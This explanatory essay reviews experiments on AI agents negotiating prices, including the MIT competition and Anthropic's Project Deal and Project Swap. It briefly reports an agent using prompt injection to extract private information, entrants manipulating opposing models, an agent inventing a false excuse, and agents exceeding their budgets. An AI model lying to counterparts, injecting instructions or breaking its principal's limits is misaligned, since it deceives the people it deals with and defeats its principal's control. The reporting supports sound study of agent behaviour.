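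Therapist 2.0 was following instructions to open with an extreme offer and keep every counteroffer in its own favour, even if that seemed unfair. It used warmth to extract information and keep the buyer talking. A fair-minded principal who chose an agent for its warmth score could therefore end up with a tough one. An agent that refuses $92 can also do so politely. The two traits did not interfere with each other, so there is no sign that politeness would weaken its refusal.

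The satisfaction ratings do not show whether a deal was fair either. Counterparts gave an average rating of about 5.7 on a seven-point scale after chair deals, and the overall average implies a rating of about 3.4 after an impasse. Among completed deals, the standard deviation was only about 0.15 for ratings but about $29 for gains, so agents were about equally satisfied with good and bad prices. Fifty more points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by about 0.25 across all chair negotiations but by only about 0.01 when there was a deal, so warm agents left better impressions mainly by avoiding impasses.

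These ratings came from models, and people might feel differently about paying $126. To check, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read 228 records of negotiations involving people and predict how a participant had rated each one. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. Vaccaro and colleagues also let people bargain with the competition's agents, but the 1,550 negotiations reported so far are only about eight per agent, and they estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100.

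Warm agents may also have had other strengths. Entrants wrote their own prompts, and the main analysis adjusts only for warmth and dominance, so it cannot separate the effect of a friendly tone from that of careful instructions. An agent called Loser, which scored 0 for both traits, was told only to be the worst negotiator possible. It held out for $200 in a chair sale where the buyer had an alternative at $120. One agent out of 197 has little influence on the averages, but it shows that a low warmth score can reflect a bad prompt as well as a cold one. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote itself a detailed analysis before each negotiation, and some other entrants did well by manipulating the model on the other side.

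The results may also depend on the use of GPT-4o-mini. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, when agents could exchange only numbers, sellers running on this model tended to reveal their limit early, which weakened their position. *PieArena* (2026), a later benchmark, found that leading models negotiate about as well as business-school students, and such models may be less easily swayed by a friendly counterpart. But even strong recent models conceded too much to warm messages from scripted counterparts, whose tone never affected the prices they proposed. In the MIT competition, a warm prompt could also change the agent's own offers, which may be why warm agents got slightly worse prices.

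Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. A seller who urgently needs to get rid of her bicycle would be in that position.

### What happens when everyone adjusts

An agent's warmth benefits its counterpart more than the agent itself. In the chair negotiations, 50 more points of warmth raised an agent's own average gain by $3.00 and its counterpart's by $4.50, and the counterpart also gained more in the other three scenarios. If only two agents existed, the warmer one would earn less than its rival. Among 197 agents, each rival meets the warm agent in only two of its 392 negotiations per scenario, so the warmth adds little to any rival's average and the warm agent earns more overall. Principals who copied the most successful agents in a large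 market would tend to make their own agents warmer, and everyone would reach more deals.

Dominance mostly moves money from one side to the other. In the chair negotiations, 50 more points of dominance raised an agent's average gain by $3.00 and lowered its counterpart's by $2.50. Each principal therefore has a reason to make its agent more dominant, but if they all do, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

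On average, the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final, even though warmth had raised gains in the practice round and dominance had made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure pushed entrants towards dominance. Principals who see only their own agent's ranking may easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

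All of these estimates are averages against the agents that happened to enter. They do not show whether a tough agent would do better in a population of mostly warm ones, which a principal would need to know before choosing an agent in such a market. Vaccaro and colleagues did not run a simulation like the one Baarslag and colleagues ran for the 2011 negotiating programs, in which entrants could switch to better strategies.

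### The comparison with Axelrod

The MIT researchers modelled their competition on Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that the success of warm agents parallels that of "nice" strategies in those tournaments. The comparison is accurate in one respect, because tit-for-tat won without outscoring any single opponent, and warm agents likewise came out ahead while earning less from each deal.

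But in Axelrod's tournaments, "nice" described what a player does. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the first rule of tit-for-tat as never defecting first. A warm agent can break that rule, as Therapist 2.0 did when it opened with an extreme demand in a friendly tone. An agent that opens at $80 in a curt message would be nice in Axelrod's sense but cold in Vaccaro's.

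The MIT scores also don't measure retaliation, which protects tit-for-tat from exploitation. The dominance score doesn't capture it, because a dominant prompt tells the agent to be firm with everyone. The games also differ, since Axelrod's players met the same opponent move after move, while the MIT agents could not remember earlier negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing whether warmth helps more when agents remember past dealings.

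### Conditional prompts remain untested

Each agent in the competition had one warmth score and one dominance score across all its counterparts. A conditionally fair agent, told to be warm with fair counterparts and cold with tough ones, might get a warmth score near the middle, just like an agent that was lukewarm with everyone, so the scores cannot be used to distinguish the two.

At least one entrant seems to have tried the idea. In a published negotiation over a chair, an agent called Adaptive Tit-for-Tat Bot was the buyer and The Art of the Deal was the seller. The bot offered $100, and the seller demanded $150. The bot then raised its offer to $125, more than the store's price of $120, before the seller had conceded anything. When the seller came down to $140, the bot went back to $120, and it finally walked away. It was right to refuse $140 when the store charged less, but its offers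 did not match the seller's concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues report no score for the bot, and one conversation is little evidence of how well the strategy works.

No later competition appears to have tested such prompts directly either. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models seven personas for a price negotiation, including cooperative, selfish and cunning ones, but each persona kept the same attitude throughout. Cosentino and colleagues made agents ask for something in return for each concession, which differs from matching the counterpart's concessions. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a successor to the contest that Nice Tit for Tat entered, rewards agents for good agreements and for misleading their opponents about their preferences. A Yale University study, described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), compares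 five leading models to find which does best.

A direct test could use two measures of reciprocity proposed in *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents. One is how much more often an agent cooperates with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The other is how much less likely it is to cooperate after a partner has exploited it than after both have cooperated. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to publish their prompts and transcripts, so other researchers could look for similar patterns in the agents' offers. They would first have to decide which offers count as exploitation. In the chair sale, they could compare each price with the known midpoint of $80, but in the contract negotiations they would also need a rule for comparing one side's points with the other's.

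## Project Deal: what people's instructions to their agents changed

Entrants in the MIT competition wrote prompts to win a ranking, and nobody owned the chair. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that people really owned, following instructions those people gave for their own reasons. Some people asked for friendly bargaining and others for hard bargaining, so the trial gives a rough idea of what people give up with each preference.

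### A week of trading by proxy

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a prompt for that person's agent. The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging system, where software picked them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not intervene or approve anything.

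The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, counted, and participants did not learn which it was until they had rated the results. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and people then met to exchange the goods.

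A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In a negotiation over a broken folding bicycle, with Opus agents on both sides, the seller's agent asked for about $75 and Rowan's agent tearfully offered $55. The seller's agent made a friendly suggestion to split the difference, and they settled on $65. That is halfway between the opening offers, but it may not be halfway between the two sides' limits. If the seller's agent had opened at $85 and made the same suggestion, the price would have been $70.

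### Hard bargaining with little to show for it

One participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were coworkers. Another told his agent to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify everyone who asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers were not clearly more or less likely to make a sale, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

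The choice of model made a clearer difference. The table compares the two, with a rough 95 percent range for each estimate, calculated from the published p-values. If a range includes zero, the data do not show whether there was any effect.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on the price | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asked for hard bargaining (allowing for asking price) | +$0.95 | −$0.76 to +$2.66 |
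| Buyer asked for hard bargaining | +$0.56 | −$3.33 to +$4.45 |
| Seller had Opus instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 |
| Buyer had Opus instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |

The trial found no benefit from aggressive instructions, but it was too small to rule one out. The ranges around the estimated effects are wide, and hard bargaining could have saved buyers as much as $3.33 per item, a sixth of the average price and more than the estimated saving from a better model.

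Project Deal's result may not conflict with the MIT results. In the chair negotiations, agents with a much more dominant prompt gained an extra $4 per deal, or 5 percent of the chair's fair price of $80. Five percent of Project Deal's average price of $20 is $1, close to the estimate for aggressive sellers. Project Deal, with 69 people, was too small to detect an effect of that size, which the MIT study could detect across 180,000 negotiations.

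People also chose their own instructions, whereas their models in the mixed runs were assigned at random. Those who asked for hard bargaining may have owned better things or known more about what their things were worth, and the trial cannot fully separate these differences from the effect of the instructions.

Anthropic doubts that the agents ignored what people asked for, citing Rowan's cowboy agent, which stayed in character. But a way of talking is easier to adopt than a way of bargaining, and the cowboy split the difference like any other accommodating agent. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested also kept their own bargaining style against every kind of counterpart. If Claude did the same here, the aggressive agents may have sounded tougher than they were, and the trial would be better evidence about Claude than about whether tough bargaining gets better deals.

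### The asking price is an instruction too

A seller can be tough but polite by asking a high price. Controlling for the asking price therefore removes part of her toughness from the comparison.

Anthropic measured where each sale price fell between the seller's minimum and her asking price. Suppose two sellers have identical bicycles and the same minimum of $60. One asks for $100 and sells at $80, while the other asks for $120 and sells at $90. Both sold halfway up their range, so they score the same on this measure, although the second seller earned $10 more. Some of the $6 that disappeared from the comparison may have been a real reward for asking for more. The $6 may also just reflect aggressive sellers having more valuable things to sell.

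Another experiment also suggests that the numbers in an agent's instructions matter. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They told every buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price, but gave it one of five budgets, from 20 percent above retail price to 20 percent below wholesale cost. Agents with large budgets settled more readily, and agents with small ones got significantly bigger discounts on the same products.

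A buyer who tells his agent that he could pay $100 may therefore pay more than one who mentions only $80, even if both ask their agents to be firm. This fits the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues studied, in which the final price followed the first price proposed. A principal who wants to be fair but not exploited is probably better off setting a limit of $80 than asking the agent to be tough with tough sellers. With that limit, though, the agent will also turn away an honest seller whose minimum is $84.

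The model may still break the limit, though. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents sometimes spent more than their budgets and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. Some buyers' agents even offered more than the retail price. An important limit is safer in ordinary code around the model, like the wrapper that blocks any agreement above $80.

### Worse deals that nobody minded

In the runs that mixed the two models, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 44 items that Opus sold in one of these runs and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35 after asking for $40. Opus sold the folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, even though the seller and the buyer were the same people both times.

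The gap would matter more for expensive goods if it grew in proportion to the price, which the trial did not test. The $2.68 that Opus added for sellers is about 13 percent of the average price. On a bicycle worth $80, the same percentage would be almost $11, nearly the whole difference between the fair price and the hard one.

Zhu and colleagues found large differences between models too. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but closed few deals, so it earned less overall than the best sellers, which balanced profit per sale with the number of deals.

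In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Project Deal, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. The results may differ because only the seller knew the wholesale cost in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

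People in Project Deal did not seem to notice that a weaker model had cost them money. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. They saw what they had bought and sold in each run without knowing which model was responsible, and 17 preferred the Opus result while 11 preferred the Haiku one. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference.

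A buyer can't see the seller's limit, so if he asks his agent to refuse unfair prices, he can't tell from his own satisfaction whether it did. He would do better to check a record of the offers his agent received and refused, or compare the price with similar sales.

Unequal models could also spread the benefits of fair bargaining unevenly. Vaccaro, whose team ran the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But Colliander (2026) reports in the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the gap could widen instead if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most money.

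### A price for generosity

A second trial came closer to measuring how much an agent loses by being considerate. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. According to Colliander, 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to look out for everyone getting a book they liked.

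The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results by six times as much. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, so this comparison, unlike the one in Project Deal, does not depend on which people happened to give which instructions.

凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how some of the considerate agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower on their principals' lists so that every agent could get one. For a principal who cares about the other participants, a loss of 0.02 seems small.

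However, these agents' generosity was unconditional, because they had been told to consider everyone, including the ruthless half of the market. A conditionally fair agent would have made concessions to other considerate agents but not to ruthless ones. Neither trial tested such a rule, which might have removed the ruthless agents' small advantage or might have left some people without a book.

Books are also easier to share out than money. If two people want different books, both can get what they want, so neither has much reason to bargain hard. In a sale where only the price is negotiated, a buyer who looks after the seller loses exactly as much as the seller gains.

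### What a short interview can miss

An agent can represent a person's fairness preference only if it has information about that preference. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic tested how well the agents could reproduce the rankings after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61 percent of pairs in the right order, or about 27 of the 45 pairs in each ranking, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. The researchers were pleased with this result for such a short conversation, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

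In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

A preference for fairness is harder to describe than a taste in books. The participant who did not want to seem like a haggler was thinking of coworkers, and might want a much firmer agent when buying from a car dealer. Another person might object to unequal gains even if nobody would find out. Both could ask for "friendly" bargaining, but only the second would want an agent to turn down $92 from a stranger.

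The wording of the instructions may also matter. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with 2025 work by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they prompt both affect how well their agents perform. If this is common, two people with the same model and the same idea of a fair deal could still get different prices.

### How far the result stretches

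Project Deal gives some support to the idea that people can keep a preference for fairness without getting worse deals. Participants who did not ask for aggressive bargaining did not do detectably worse than those who did. However, Anthropic compared aggressive instructions with all others, so this result combines people who asked for kindness with people who expressed no view.

It was also easy to be nice in this market. The participants were volunteers who worked together and would meet to hand over the goods. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and Anthropic had supplied the spending money. Every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It warns that companies could give their agents very different incentives, and that some agents might try to extract private information or trick others into unwanted actions. An agent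 faces a different problem when it meets a seller built to press for $92 in thousands of negotiations a day.

A conditional rule would have made little difference in such a market. A buyer's agent that disliked a price could choose from hundreds of other items, so its principal would rarely have lost much if it refused. A better test would randomly assign some people conditionally fair agents and include sellers that hold out for high prices. The researchers could then record how often those agents refused, whether the sellers lowered their prices, and how many good deals the refusals prevented.

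### What an agent owes the other side

An agent's behavior depends on the rules of the company that trains the model as well as on its principal's instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account, such as third parties in a conversation. In a negotiation, the counterpart belongs to the second group, so an agent working for a buyer should still consider the seller's interests.

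The rule on honesty is stricter. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, although it may keep its opinions to itself. On that reading, an agent could decline to reveal that its buyer would pay $100, but it could not claim that the buyer had only $70. Many human hagglers would find this a handicap. The rule would also forbid the misleading tactics that the informed agents used in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, which did not get them good prices anyway.

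One agent in Project Deal would have broken this rule. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online instead of acting as an agent. The false excuse did no harm there, but the same habit could lead an agent to invent a rival buyer in a price negotiation.

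Askell and Carlsmith justify the strict standard partly on the grounds that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same argument could apply to refusals. The buyer and seller of a bicycle may never meet again, but the model behind the buyer's agent will negotiate with many other sellers. If it reliably refuses $92, sellers can learn that from one another's experience, even if each deals with a given buyer only once.

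Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgment instead of fixed rules, except where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Bargaining looks like such a case, because an agent that decides each time whether a price of $92 is reasonable gives every seller a reason to argue that it is.

They also want Claude to be open about any help it holds back. If a buyer tells his agent to squeeze a desperate seller and the model is unwilling, it should say so rather than return with a softer deal and imply that this was the best available. The buyer should at least know when his agent is being generous with his money without being asked, and telling him keeps his idea of fairness separate from the developer's.

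These principles leave many details of negotiation unsettled, and Anthropic seems to be working on them. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网, the newspaper's sources said the company was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, and considering how often an agent should check with its principal and how to make it suspicious enough of other agents without making it paranoid. Some suspicion is necessary, because agents may face tricks like the one in the MIT competition, where an agent tried to obtain private information by hiding instructions in its messages, which is called prompt injection.

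Frequent checks would also make it harder for the agent to hold firm, because a buyer who sees each offer can overrule the agent's refusal, as in Gerratana and Koçkesen's model.

The company has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The document could record that a buyer wants equal splits with fair sellers and no deal with tough ones. It would deter a tough seller only if she could see it and had reason to believe the buyer would not change it during the negotiation.

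A written mandate would also help settle what counts as doing the job badly. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price, and suggest that agents may need a similar licence and a test of whether they have understood their clients. A seller's agent that accepted $80 from a buyer willing to pay $92 would have failed its client under a simple best-price duty, but would have done what she wanted if she had signed a mandate asking for an equal split.
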